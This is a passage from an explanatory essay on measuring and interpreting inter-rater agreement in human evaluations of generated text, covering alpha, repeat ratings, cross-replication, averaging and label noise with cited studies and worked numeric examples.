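In a second round, the experts looked again at each summary where two of their scores differed by more than two points, and they could see their colleagues' scores. Alpha rose from 0.41 to 0.71, enough to pass the lower conventional cut-off.

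*LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) used the same approach for a more recent dataset. Three researchers in the field rated 14 summaries for each of 50 products on seven criteria. When their scores differed by two points or more, they discussed the summary until the gap was one point or less. Average agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.86.

That rule alone guarantees high agreement, even if the raters settle every argument by tossing a coin. When three raters never differ by more than one point, the average squared difference between them is at most two thirds. If their scores are spread evenly over a five-point scale, alpha with the squared distance is then at least 0.83. With a narrower spread, such as a variance of 1.2, it is still at least about 0.72.

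Krippendorff's warning about settling doubts by consensus applies to the second-round coefficient, which shows how far three people could agree with each other, not whether three others would give the same scores. Fabbri and colleagues recognised part of this risk. They noted that experts who see each other's scores may drift towards the average, and encouraged them to stay critical.

The revised scores may still be better than the originals. The teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study corrected real lapses when they looked again, and a rater who has missed a repeated phrase should be free to fix the score. Researchers can use the revised scores and still report first-round agreement as the measure of reproducibility. To find out how reproducible the revised scores are, they would have to take a second panel separately through the whole process, including the discussion, and compare the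 two panels' results.

Discussion before the main round can also expose gaps in the instructions. The team can then revise the instructions and give them to raters who took no part in the discussion. Any improvement in their agreement would come from the written instructions, which other researchers can reuse.

Another option is to ask a narrower question. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), raters checked whether a summary contained particular facts, one at a time, instead of scoring its overall quality. Alpha was about 0.75, compared with 0.49 for the crowd workers in *SummEval*. The two studies used different summaries, which may explain some of the gap. The narrower question also leaves out other qualities, such as whether the summary is easy to read.

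### Mistakes in running the experiment

Even good raters with clear instructions can produce useless data if the researchers make mistakes. The ReproHum project planned for several laboratories to repeat published human evaluations of language systems. Belz, Thomson and colleagues reported in 2023 that only 13% of the papers they considered were practical to repeat and had enough obtainable information. All but one of the experiments they selected had flaws that made it doubtful whether a repeat would be meaningful. They changed their plan and decided to standardise each experiment before running it twice.

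Thomson, Reiter and Belz (2024), in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, reported flaws in every experiment they had selected to repeat. Some researchers had given raters texts from the wrong system. Others had departed from standard scientific practice or published numbers that did not match their data. In a blog post about the findings, *common flaws in nlp evaluation experiments*, Reiter (2024) blames a research culture that puts too little emphasis on careful experiments.

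Suppose a bug attaches one rater's scores to the wrong stories for a fifth of the items. Two raters who would have had an alpha of 0.80 will then have about 0.64, because their scores on those items match only by chance. The team might blame the raters or decide that story quality is subjective, although they would have found the bug by checking the data file.

Loading the wrong texts may not lower alpha. If every rater sees the same wrong story, they can agree about it perfectly, and the published comparison will be about a system nobody meant to test. High agreement therefore does not rule out some of the most serious mistakes.

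Most of the remedies are ordinary. Thomson and colleagues recommend registering the plan in advance, testing the code, running more pilots and correcting errors after publication. *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems* (Thomson and Belz, 2024) traces many mistakes to manual steps and suggests automating as many of these as is practical. A pilot with a few texts of obviously different quality would catch the bug in the example above, since competent raters should agree about those texts.

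This evidence does not show how often procedural mistakes cause low agreement. The ReproHum findings concern flaws in experiments, and raters can agree even in a flawed experiment. Still, the findings make it risky to attribute low agreement to subjectivity before checking the procedure.

### Raters who let AI do the rating

Crowd workers can now use a chatbot to do their work. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers who collect written answers from crowd workers, and 44% had noticed AI use in their data. Of those, 93% had expected it, but half were unsure what precautions to take. They mostly detected it from a distinctive writing style or suspiciously fast answers.

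The 44% is a share of researchers, so it doesn't show what share of answers came from AI, and it concerns only written answers. AI use may be less tempting when the task is to click a number from 1 to 5, but it is harder to detect because a rating has no writing style to check. Fast answers are still a clue, though people also rush without AI.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) provides indirect evidence on whether crowd workers use AI for rating tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 165 crowd workers in the United States to text-labelling tasks, most of them from published papers, with 20 texts per task. They blocked copying and pasting and added several checks for bots. The workers' labels matched those of other human coders less well than a language model's labels did. If most workers had secretly relied on a similar model, their labels should have matched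 about as well as the model's. Widespread AI use therefore seems unlikely in this experiment, although the precautions may have prevented it.

These workers disagreed more on texts that also divided other human coders or language models, so carelessness doesn't fully explain their disagreements either. They were responding at least partly to what the texts said.

Secret AI use by raters would often raise agreement. Suppose half of all ratings come from one model that always gives the same text the same score, and alpha is 0.30 both between two people and between a person and the model. In a quarter of the pairs, both ratings will come from the model and match exactly, so alpha will rise to about 0.48 even though the human raters are no more consistent. The ratings are no longer independent, much as when raters settle their scores by discussion, and alpha partly measures the model's consistency.

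## How can the two causes be told apart?

A single round of ratings cannot show whether raters disagreed because their tastes differ or because they made mistakes. To see why, it helps to split each rating into four parts:

rating = item quality + rater strictness + personal taste for that item + error

Item quality is what raters in general think of a story. Strictness is one rater's habit of scoring every story low or high. Taste is a lasting difference between how much that rater likes a particular story and how much other people do. Error is everything that would change if the rater scored the story again, such as the effect of a lapse of attention.

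Suppose one rater gives a story a 2 while the others average 4. If that rater's scores usually run half a point below everyone else's, strictness explains half a point of the gap. The remaining point and a half could be taste or error. Adding raters doesn't help separate the two, because each new rater also scores the story only once, leaving a gap that could be either. Chew and colleagues, whose model has similar parts, warn that the parts can become impossible to separate with few raters and few repeats.

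Here are two imaginary groups of raters, with the variance that each part contributes to their scores:

| | Raters with different tastes | Raters who make mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Item quality | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Strictness | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Taste | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Error | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Total | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Agreement between raters | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Agreement of raters with themselves | 0.80 | 0.52 |

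Scores from two different raters share only the effect of story quality, so agreement between raters is 1.0/2.5, or 0.40, in both groups. When one rater scores the same stories twice, the scores also share the effects of that rater's strictness and taste, so self-agreement is 2.0/2.5, or 0.80, in the first group and 1.3/2.5, or 0.52, in the second.

The two kinds of agreement together give the share of the disagreement that comes from error:

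error share = (1 − agreement of raters with themselves) / (1 − agreement between raters)

The share is 33% (0.20/0.60) for the raters with different tastes and 80% (0.48/0.60) for the raters who make mistakes. Unlike alpha, it doesn't depend on how much the stories differ in quality, because the total variance cancels out.

### Repeat ratings

Researchers can therefore learn a lot by having the same people rate some items again, but they rarely do so. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how well raters agreed with themselves. They suggest interpreting the two kinds of agreement together:

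| | Low agreement between raters | High agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement with themselves | Subjective question | Straightforward question |
| Low agreement with themselves | Ambiguous or difficult question, or poor ratings | Systematic errors, or values that changed over time |

If both kinds of agreement are low, the table helps little, because the cause could be an ambiguous text or a careless rater. A reader who can see two meanings in a story's ending may choose one in March and the other in April without making a mistake. The formula above counts that change as error, so a large error share doesn't prove that anyone was careless.

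Abercrombie and colleagues tried the method on four labelling tasks. They chose items that earlier raters had disagreed on. Sixteen crowd workers labelled 50 items for each task and labelled them again two weeks later. The last column below applies the formula to the study's percentages.

| Task | Agreement between raters | Agreement with themselves | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
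| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 77% |

Raters disagreed with each other about a third of the time and with their own earlier labels about a quarter of the time. Most of the disagreement on these items was therefore unstable, as it would be if raters were making mistakes. A few bad raters cannot explain this, because every rater's self-agreement was between 67.5% and 81.5%.

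In this experiment, stable differences between people made up the largest share of the disagreement on whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers often assume that this judgement is objective and that judgements of offence or sentiment are subjective. The samples are small and the items unusual, but the result suggests that researchers should not decide whether a task is subjective from its name.

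Abercrombie and colleagues also tested whether their table gives the right explanations, but the results did not support it. Two researchers labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and these labels did not predict either kind of agreement. However, the two researchers agreed only weakly with each other (kappas ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across the tasks), so their labels were unlikely to confirm the table even if it were correct.

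Repeat ratings can make raters look too consistent if they remember their earlier answers. If the error-prone raters above copied 40% of their first scores from memory, their self-agreement would rise from 0.52 to about 0.71, and much of their error would be mistaken for taste. Most of the papers in the review that stated or implied an interval repeated the items within a single session, so memory probably raised their figures. Waiting longer reduces this problem, but people's views may change in the meantime. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a study of matching words between translations in which self-agreement fell steadily as the gap grew from one week to a month.

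Misunderstandings can also persist. A rater who thinks 1 is the best score will probably still think so two weeks later, and one who takes "fluent" to mean grammatical will apply the same definition again. The formula counts both as taste or strictness. Repeat ratings can therefore separate lasting differences from passing ones, but researchers need other evidence to tell whether a lasting difference is legitimate.

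A team also needs enough repeated ratings. If one rater scores 50 stories twice, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.67 to 0.88 for a self-agreement of 0.80 and roughly 0.28 to 0.70 for a self-agreement of 0.52. These intervals overlap, so it is better to combine repeats from several raters.

### A second pool of raters

Researchers can also give the same items to new people. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, extend kappa to measure agreement between two pools of raters:

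cross-kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement between pools / expected disagreement between pools)

Observed disagreement compares ratings of the same item, always taking one rating from each pool. Expected disagreement compares ratings from the two pools whatever items they belong to. If raters within each pool often disagree, cross-kappa will be low even when the pools have the same overall opinion of every item. Wong and colleagues therefore also divide it by the agreement inside the pools:

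normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(agreement within pool 1 × agreement within pool 2)

The measure approximates the correlation between the two pools' average ratings of each item, corrected for noise in individual ratings. A value of 1 means that the new pool reproduced the first pool's results as well as that noise allows.

Wong and colleagues applied both measures to four million judgements of facial expressions in videos, which they collected from raters in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur. All the raters saw the same videos and used the same form. These are some of the results:

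| Emotion | Pools | Agreement within each pool | Cross-kappa | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.51 and 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contemplation | Mexico City and Budapest | 0.05 and 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Contentment | Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 and 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

Agreement on awe would fail any conventional cut-off, yet raters in Mexico City and Kuala Lumpur largely agreed about which faces showed more of it. Raters within each city agreed much more about contentment, but the two cities did not agree with each other at all. "Contentment" may have meant different things to them, or one pool may have developed its own convention. A researcher with only one of these pools would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

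When agreement within the pools is very low, a small change in cross-kappa can change the normalised value a lot. For contemplation, a cross-kappa of 0.04 instead of 0.07 would have reduced the normalised value from 0.90 to about 0.51. The 0.90 is therefore less trustworthy than the 0.91 for sadness, and Wong and colleagues leave confidence intervals to future work.

Cross-kappa does not separate personal taste from error. If a team replaced either of the imaginary groups above with similar people, agreement between the old and new pools would again be 0.40, and the normalised value would be 1. The measure can detect a difference between whole pools, such as the crowd workers and experts in *SummEval*, whose average scores were almost uncorrelated.

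Valid disagreement should recur in a new study, so to test for it, researchers need to compare how the two pools of raters split as well as their averages. Suppose half the stories in a set divide readers evenly, and each of the others gets the same yes-or-no answer from 90% of readers. Two panels of three people rate every story. The second panel will split on 62% of the stories that split the first panel, and on 39% of those on which the first panel was unanimous. If every story were equally likely to divide a panel, the two rates would be equal.

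With three people in each panel, a study would need about 140 stories to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. Larger panels would need fewer stories. Even then, recurring splits would rule out only lapses that are equally likely on every story, because hard questions with a right answer, such as the bat-and-ball puzzle, also divide one group after another.

Wong and colleagues suggest a cheaper version for a team that already has ratings from crowd workers. People the team trusts, such as specialists or the researchers themselves, rate a random sample of the same items. If the crowd workers agree with each other much more than the trusted raters do, they may have colluded or followed instructions that made the question too simple. If they agree much less, the instructions may be unclear or some workers may be unqualified, but the crowd may also be more diverse. If agreement within the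 two groups is similar, the team still needs to check that the groups agree with each other.

### Items with known answers

Neither repeat ratings nor a second pool can show that a rater is right. For that, researchers need some items with known answers.

Even a subjective evaluation can include a few items with known answers. To test ratings of coherence, a team can shuffle the paragraphs of a good story. To test ratings of relevance, it can pair a story with the wrong prompt. Attentive raters who understand the question should give these items low scores. For arithmetic, the team can include sums it has already checked.

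Raters' accuracy on the checks limits how much of the disagreement carelessness can explain. Suppose raters answer 95% of yes-or-no checks correctly. If they made mistakes at the same rate on the real items, and all those items had a right answer, two raters would agree about 90% of the time. If they agree only 65% of the time, something else must explain most of the disagreement. The real items may be harder than the checks, the criterion may be vague, or opinions may differ.

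Checks are usually easier than the real items, so passing them shows attention more than skill. A rater can notice shuffled paragraphs and still miss a contradiction between two chapters. A few checks also give only a rough estimate of a rater's accuracy. If a rater passes 19 out of 20, the estimate is 95%, but the confidence interval runs from about 75% to almost 100%.

Checks can do harm if their answers are matters of opinion. If a team decides that one story is "clearly moving" and dismisses everyone who rates it low, agreement will rise because the team has removed people with different tastes. Wong and colleagues also point out that nobody can score 100% against an answer key that contains errors, and that if one answer is much more common in the key than the others, raters can score well by always giving it.

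### Asking raters for reasons

A rater's explanation can reveal a mistake that the rating alone would hide. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) used explanations to separate errors from legitimate variation. Chew and colleagues later analysed the study's labels for 500 sentence pairs. For each pair, raters decided whether the second sentence was true, false or neither, assuming the first was true. The pairs came from a dataset of items on which raters had already disagreed.

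The four raters later judged the pooled reasons, including their own. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the raters who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it.

In one pair, the first sentence says the price of newspaper inserts "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second says they can cost as much as $5. One rater labelled the second sentence false because the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. The rater rejected that reason when they saw it again, presumably because a lowest price doesn't rule out a higher one. Two of the other three raters accepted the reason, so a majority vote would have missed the error.

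Removing labels that raters had rejected themselves raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50:

| Labels included | Label-and-reason pairs | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| All labels from the first round | 1,933 | 0.35 |
| Labels whose own raters still accepted them | 1,712 | 0.50 |
| Labels that at least two of the other three raters accepted | 1,601 | 0.69 |

Disagreement relative to chance fell from 0.65 to 0.50, so the mistakes that raters admitted to account for roughly a quarter of it. The 0.69 is weaker evidence about what causes the remaining disagreement, because keeping only the labels that other people accept removes unpopular opinions along with errors. Agreement will therefore tend to rise even if every rater was careful.

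Raters may also defend a bad answer or give up a good one. They saw everyone else's reasons alongside their own, so some may have changed their minds to fit in. They also differed greatly in how ready they were to reject their own labels. Chew and colleagues found that a typical rater rejected about 7%, and estimated that a rater one standard deviation more self-critical would reject about 21% and one standard deviation less self-critical about 2%. These figures are rough because there were only four raters, but they suggest that the number of "errors" depends partly on how willing each rater is to admit them.

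Chew and colleagues also found that certain raters tended to accept certain other raters' reasons, even after allowing for how strict each rater was and how confusing each item was. This could mean that raters had lasting differences in interpretation. But two raters might also accept each other's reasons because they share a bad shortcut or have expertise that the others lack. Some pairings matched raters with themselves, so a preference for one's own work could contribute too. Chew and colleagues therefore describe such a pattern as "evidence toward, not a proof of" legitimate variation.

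Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested the method only on sentence pairs, but it should suit many judgements of stories. If a rater gives a low score for coherence because "the sister disappears after the first chapter", anyone can check the story, and if she returns in chapter three, the score is based on a mistake. A rater who says that the ending is too sentimental is expressing a taste, which no passage in the story can refute.

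The explanations take time. In *VariErr NLI*, each person spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or about five minutes per sentence pair. A team evaluating long stories could save time by asking for reasons only where scores are far apart, but it would miss cases where raters agree for bad reasons.

### Patterns in the disagreements

Researchers can get some evidence from their existing ratings by checking whether the disagreements form a pattern. Careless mistakes should be random, while differences in taste, strictness or definition should produce the same kind of disagreement repeatedly. *Systematic and Random Disagreement and the Reliability of Nominal Data* proposes measuring systematic and random disagreement separately and reporting both measures with alpha.

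Reidsma and Carletta showed why patterns in labeling errors matter by simulating a program that learns to assign labels from examples people have labeled imperfectly. When the simulated people made random errors, the program learned to ignore them, even at low levels of agreement. When the simulated people overused one of the five labels, the program learned to overuse it too. It then appeared more accurate than it was, because the researchers tested it on labels with the same fault. If the true relationship in the data was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.80.

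Reidsma and Carletta suggest testing for such patterns by looking only at the items on which two raters disagreed and checking whether one rater's labels are related to the other's. If the disagreements are random, they say, there should be no relationship.

That is not quite right, because leaving out the agreements itself creates a relationship between the two raters' labels. With two labels the relationship is always perfect, since whenever one rater says "yes" the other must have said "no". With more labels it is weaker but still strong. Suppose two raters name the main flaw in each story as plot, character or style, and they disagree on 60 stories. If each of the six possible pairs of differing labels occurs ten times, the disagreements have no pattern, but a standard chi-squared test gives 30 on four degrees of freedom, which is highly significant. The team needs a version of the test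 that accounts for the missing agreements.

Scores on a scale cause a different problem. In an example above, two raters scored varied stories from 1 to 5 and disagreed about eight of them, always by one point. Their scores for those eight have a correlation of 0.71, simply because both raters could tell good stories from bad ones.

Simpler checks avoid these difficulties. For a yes-or-no question, the team can count how often each of two raters said "yes" when they disagreed. If one of them did so in 30 of 40 disagreements, the chance of a split at least that uneven is about 0.2% if both were equally likely to say it. For a scale, the team can subtract one rater's scores from the other's and check whether the difference depends on, for example, length or genre. With three or more raters, it can recalculate agreement leaving out each person in turn, a check Reidsma and Carletta attribute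 to Krippendorff. If agreement rises a lot without one person, the team can ask that person about the instructions.

A pattern still doesn't show who is right. A rater who always scores romances lower may dislike romances or may think the prompt asked for something else. Finding no pattern isn't conclusive either, because, as Reidsma and Carletta warn, there may be too few items with two ratings to reveal one.

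### Correlation beside agreement

Raters can disagree about almost every score but still put the texts in the same order. Amidei and colleagues argue that this kind of consistency matters more than identical scores when people evaluate generated text, and that researchers should report a correlation alongside the agreement coefficient. In their largest example, three experts scored 5,822 image descriptions from 1 to 4 for correctness. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, too low for Krippendorff's cut-offs, but Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, a correlation for ordered ratings, was 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the second usually scored higher than the first, and the third higher than the second.

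Krippendorff objected to using correlation in this way long before, in a passage that Amidei and colleagues quote. Agreement requires two raters' scores to be equal (Y = X), but correlation requires only that they be linearly related (Y = a + bX). If one rater scores three stories 1, 2 and 3 and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, their scores correlate perfectly, but Krippendorff's alpha with the squared distance is 0. Hayes and Krippendorff reject Cronbach's alpha, another common measure of consistency, as a measure of agreement for the same reason.

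The constant gap doesn't change the order of the stories if both raters score every story, because it affects all the stories equally. But if each rater scores a different system's stories, the system scored by the more generous rater will seem better.

The contrast between 0.52 and 0.98 also exaggerates how consistent the experts were, because Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the scale. Ignoring that order greatly lowered agreement for the election articles described earlier.

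Gamma, meanwhile, leaves out many of the comparisons that would lower it. It takes every pair of items and checks whether the two raters put them in the same order:

gamma = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (pairs in the same order + pairs in the opposite order)

Gamma drops any pair of items that either rater scores the same. Suppose two raters mark 20 stories good or bad. They agree that five are good and five are bad, but the first rater calls the other ten good and the second calls them bad. They agree on half the stories, and Fleiss' kappa is 0. Gamma is 1, because it uses only 25 of the 190 pairs and both raters order all 25 the same way.

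Short scales therefore make extreme values of gamma easy to reach. In a pilot by Amidei and colleagues, three native English speakers gave yes-or-no judgements of the fluency of ten questions. Gamma was 1, although kappa was below 0.40. In another of their datasets, two raters had a gamma of −1 on a two-point scale, which would mean they always put questions in opposite orders. Amidei and colleagues point out that ignoring the minus sign would raise that pair's average across criteria to 0.72, but this would treat complete opposition as consistency.

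The gamma of 0.98 is still good evidence that the image experts were not guessing. When two experts both saw a difference between two descriptions, they hardly ever disagreed about which was better. Comparing two coefficients that treat the scale the same way would be a fairer measure of the effect of strictness. James describes two such versions of the intraclass correlation, one for absolute agreement and one for consistency. If the consistency version is much higher, the raters differ mainly in how strict they are.

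However, correlation cannot separate taste from error. Removing differences in strictness leaves a total variance of 2.3 both for the imaginary raters with different tastes and for those who make mistakes, so the correlation between two raters is 1.0/2.3, or 0.43, in either group.

### An order for the tests

Some of these tests need no new ratings, so it makes sense to start with those. A team with a low score could proceed as follows:

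1. Check the data file for mistakes, and recalculate agreement with a distance that suits the scale. Look at whether the texts differed enough to produce a high score.
2. Compare the raters' average scores and the direction of their disagreements. If one person stands out, ask how they understood the question.
3. Give the raters some items with known answers, ideally in a pilot. If they fail, fix the instructions or recruit other people before testing anything else.
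4. Have several raters score about 50 items again after two weeks, and calculate the error share. If it is high, look for careless rating and for texts on which individual raters change their minds.
5. If the differences are stable, ask for reasons where the scores are furthest apart. Correct factual mistakes, and rewrite the criterion if raters have defined it differently.
6. Give the revised instructions to a new pool of raters. The team has a good case that the question is subjective if the same texts divide the new pool and the raters' reasons still come down to taste.

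## Can ratings with low agreement still support a conclusion?

Ratings with low agreement can support a conclusion if that conclusion doesn't depend on any single rating. Researchers use ratings of generated text mainly to compare systems, train models and test AI judges. Random disagreement often does less harm here than a low alpha suggests, because much of it cancels out over many ratings. Systematic disagreement does not cancel out and can mislead researchers even when alpha is high.

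### Averages over raters

When several people rate the same story, their average keeps the opinion they share, while their individual departures from it partly cancel out. Spearman and Brown each published a formula for this effect in 1910:

reliability of an average of k ratings = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r, the reliability of a single rating, is 0.30, the average of five raters' scores has a reliability of 1.5/2.2, or 0.68, and the average of ten raters' scores has one of 3/3.7, or 0.81.

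Of every 100 units of variance in single ratings, 30 come from the stories and 70 from everything else. Averaging five independent ratings of each story divides the 70 by five, leaving 14. The stories then account for 30 of the remaining 44 units, or 68%.

| Reliability of single ratings | Average of 3 raters | Average of 5 | Average of 10 | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 36 |
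| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 4 |
| 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 2 |

The usual three raters are therefore enough when single ratings are moderately reliable, but not when alpha is 0.10 or 0.30.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on a well-known set of 353 word pairs. Thirteen people had scored how similar the words in each pair were, and later researchers used only the averages. Wong and Paritosh had crowd workers rate all the pairs twice more, with 13 ratings per pair each time. Single ratings from the two repeats had an alpha of 0.574. Averages of 13 had an alpha of 0.940, close to the 0.946 that the formula predicts.

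They call this second figure k-rater reliability and define it as the chance-corrected agreement between repeated sets of combined ratings. The definition also covers majority votes, for which the Spearman-Brown formula was not designed. Measuring it directly requires collecting all the ratings twice, but a team with many ratings per item can approximate a second set by resampling the first. For the original word-pair data, resampling gave a reliability of 0.953, and a formula for averages gave 0.950.

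Wong and Paritosh argue that a paper understates the reliability of its data if it uses average ratings but reports only the agreement between single ratings, which was 0.590 for the original word pairs. They recommend also reporting the reliability of the averages, but leave open whether the conventional cut-offs should apply to it.

Krippendorff's argument for 0.80 concerned correlations between coded variables, so it should apply to whatever numbers the researcher correlates, including averages. But a team can get almost any criterion past 0.80 by adding raters. If single ratings have a reliability of only 0.05, the average of 76 raters has a reliability of 0.80. Another 76 similar people would produce similar averages, but the criterion could still be vague, and one person's rating would still barely predict another's.

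The formula also assumes that raters depart from the shared opinion independently of one another. If they all favor longer texts, the formula treats that preference as part of the shared opinion, and adding raters only measures it more precisely.

### Averages over texts

Researchers who compare systems also average over texts, and rating more texts can help more than adding raters. For example, two story generators might have true average scores that differ by 0.3 points. Within each generator's stories, single ratings have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.30. The table shows the chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

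| Ratings for each generator | Standard error of the difference | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 stories, one rating each | 0.14 | 56% |
| 100 stories, three ratings each | 0.10 | 83% |
| 300 stories, one rating each | 0.08 | 96% |
| 100 stories, rated without any error | 0.08 | 97% |

A team learns almost as much about a generator from 300 noisy ratings, one for each of 300 stories, as from perfect ratings of 100 stories. It learns less if all 300 ratings go to just 100 stories, because they then cover fewer of the generator's stories. The team should still have two or more people rate some of the stories, since it cannot measure agreement otherwise.

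Rating more stories does not make up for having too few raters. A rater who dislikes ornate prose will mark down a generator that writes it, however many of its stories they read. A team that wants to say which generator readers prefer therefore needs many raters, though each can rate just a few stories from both generators.

*Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent, 2026) shows how much agreement can rise when it is measured for whole systems instead of single words. Three people marked errors in 240 texts that four systems had written from data such as weather forecasts and phone specifications. The researchers calculated alpha for the label on each token (roughly, a word), the number of errors in each text, and each system's average number of errors.

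| Kind of error | Single words | Whole texts | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Incorrect fact | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Not checkable | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Misleading | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.07 |
| Other | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

Some disagreement about which words to mark does not matter for comparing systems. One person might mark "5000 mAh" as the error and another "Li-Ion 5000 mAh". They disagree about whether to include "Li-Ion", but they have found the same mistake, and each adds one error to the system's count.

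The 0.90 supports a narrower conclusion than Song and colleagues' claim that it confirms the final rankings are valid. In their published averages, two of the systems made 0.77 and 0.79 errors per text, while the other two made 1.98 and 2.56. The gap between the pairs is wide enough to produce a high alpha, just as adding gibberish to a set of similar stories did. The 0.90 shows that the raters agreed about which two systems were worse, but not that they could separate the best two, the paper's own small model and a much larger one.

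Averaging did not make ratings of misleading statements more reliable. Single ratings had a reliability of zero, meaning the raters shared no opinion that averaging could recover, so the Spearman-Brown formula gives zero for any number of ratings. Song and colleagues attribute the low agreement to subjectivity. Rarity alone is an unlikely cause, because the human raters agreed well about "other" errors, which were almost as rare by an AI judge's count (40 texts, compared with 32 for misleading statements). A vague definition is a possible cause, since two AI judges also applied the category very differently, marking 7 and 57 misleading passages in the weather texts.

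### Agreement on rankings

Some researchers defend a low alpha by showing that their raters ranked the systems similarly. In *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) had five people score machine-written explanations of why 30 news claims were true or false. Alpha was low on all four criteria. The researchers then rescaled the scores to adjust for differences in how raters used the scale and calculated Kendall's W, which measures how similarly the raters ranked the methods that produced the explanations.

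| Criterion | Alpha | Alpha after rescaling | Kendall's W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleadingness | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Informativeness | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Soundness | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Readability | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.64 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that people disagreed about absolute scores but ranked the methods fairly consistently. Rescaling the ratings only partly supports this, since it raised alpha on all four criteria, though hardly at all for misleadingness. Every value remained far below 0.67, so most of the disagreement came from something other than how people used the scale.

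The W values also look too high next to alpha. W is 1 when everyone gives the same ranking, but it averages 0.20, not 0, when five people rank at random. With five raters, a W of 0.64 means that the average correlation between two raters' rankings is 0.55, and a W of 0.79 means that it is 0.74.

More importantly, raters can reach a high W by agreeing only about the extremes. If five people rank seven methods, all put the same one last and order the other six at random, W will average 0.50. If they also agree on the best one and order the remaining five at random, W will average 0.71, which is higher than the W for three of the four criteria.

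The comparison included methods that were likely to score at the extremes. One older method, which pasted together sentences from news reports, came last for soundness and readability. Another had an unfair advantage because the researchers had told the language model whether each claim was true. The defence therefore holds for a broad conclusion, for example that people found the pasted sentences less sound than the other explanations. It does not show that the new method beats its closest competitor. To support that claim, the researchers could compare the two methods directly and report a confidence interval for the difference.

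### Averages that describe nobody

Even a very reliable average can misrepresent what readers think. If half of 100 readers give a story a 1 and the other half give it a 5, the average is 3, a score that no reader gave. That average is still fairly stable, because another 100 readers from the same population would usually produce an average between 2.6 and 3.4.

A story that some readers love and others hate can have the same average score as a dull story that everyone scores 3. An editor who wants to avoid complaints might choose the dull story, while an editor who wants a story that some readers will love should choose the other. Neither editor can tell the two stories apart from the average, so researchers should also publish how many people gave each score.

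Divided opinion can also make the ranking of two systems depend on who the raters are. Suppose one group of raters scores system A 4 and system B 3, and another group scores A 2 and B 4. If 60% of the raters belong to the first group, B has the higher average, 3.4 to 3.2. If 80% do, A has the higher average, 3.6 to 3.2. With enough raters, either result would be highly repeatable as long as the mix of the two groups stayed the same.

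### Training a model

A program that learns from ratings can tolerate a lot of random disagreement. Reidsma and Carletta's simulation, described earlier, used 3,000 items, each with a known correct label out of five and a feature that helped to predict it. The researchers corrupted the labels to imitate human mistakes, producing 200 versions with kappas from 0 to 1. They trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the other 1,000, first against the corrupted labels and then against the correct ones.

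When the mistakes were random, the network scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones. It had learned the real relationship, but some of its correct answers counted as wrong because they didn't match the faulty test labels. For example, if a program is right 90% of the time and a random fifth of the test labels are wrong, its measured accuracy will be only about 73%.

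The program still needs more examples when the mistakes are random. If a yes-or-no label has both answers equally common, detecting a weak relationship takes roughly 1/alpha times as many examples as it would with perfect labels. If each rater gets a random 20% of the labels wrong, alpha is 0.36, which nearly triples the number of examples needed. That may be worthwhile if the alternative is to pay for three careful ratings of every item.

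Overuse of one label had the opposite effect and inflated measured accuracy, for the reason given earlier. How high kappa had to be before this stopped depended on how strongly the feature predicted the right label:

| Relationship between feature and label | Where measured accuracy became too high |
|---|---|
| Very strong | Below a kappa of about 0.55 |
| Moderate or strong | Already at kappas that the field tolerates |
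| Weak | Sometimes even above 0.80 |

Real raters can easily make this kind of mistake. Reidsma and Carletta give the example of labelling "Yeah" in a conversation, which can mean that the listener agrees or is just still listening. A rater who habitually chooses one of these labels will create a pattern that a program can learn.

The same problem could affect a model trained on people's preferences between chatbot answers. If raters favour longer answers whether or not the extra text is useful, the model will learn to favour length, and it will still score well when tested on more choices by the same raters. A team can detect the problem by testing the model on a smaller set of answer pairs that other people have judged carefully, including some in which the shorter answer is better.

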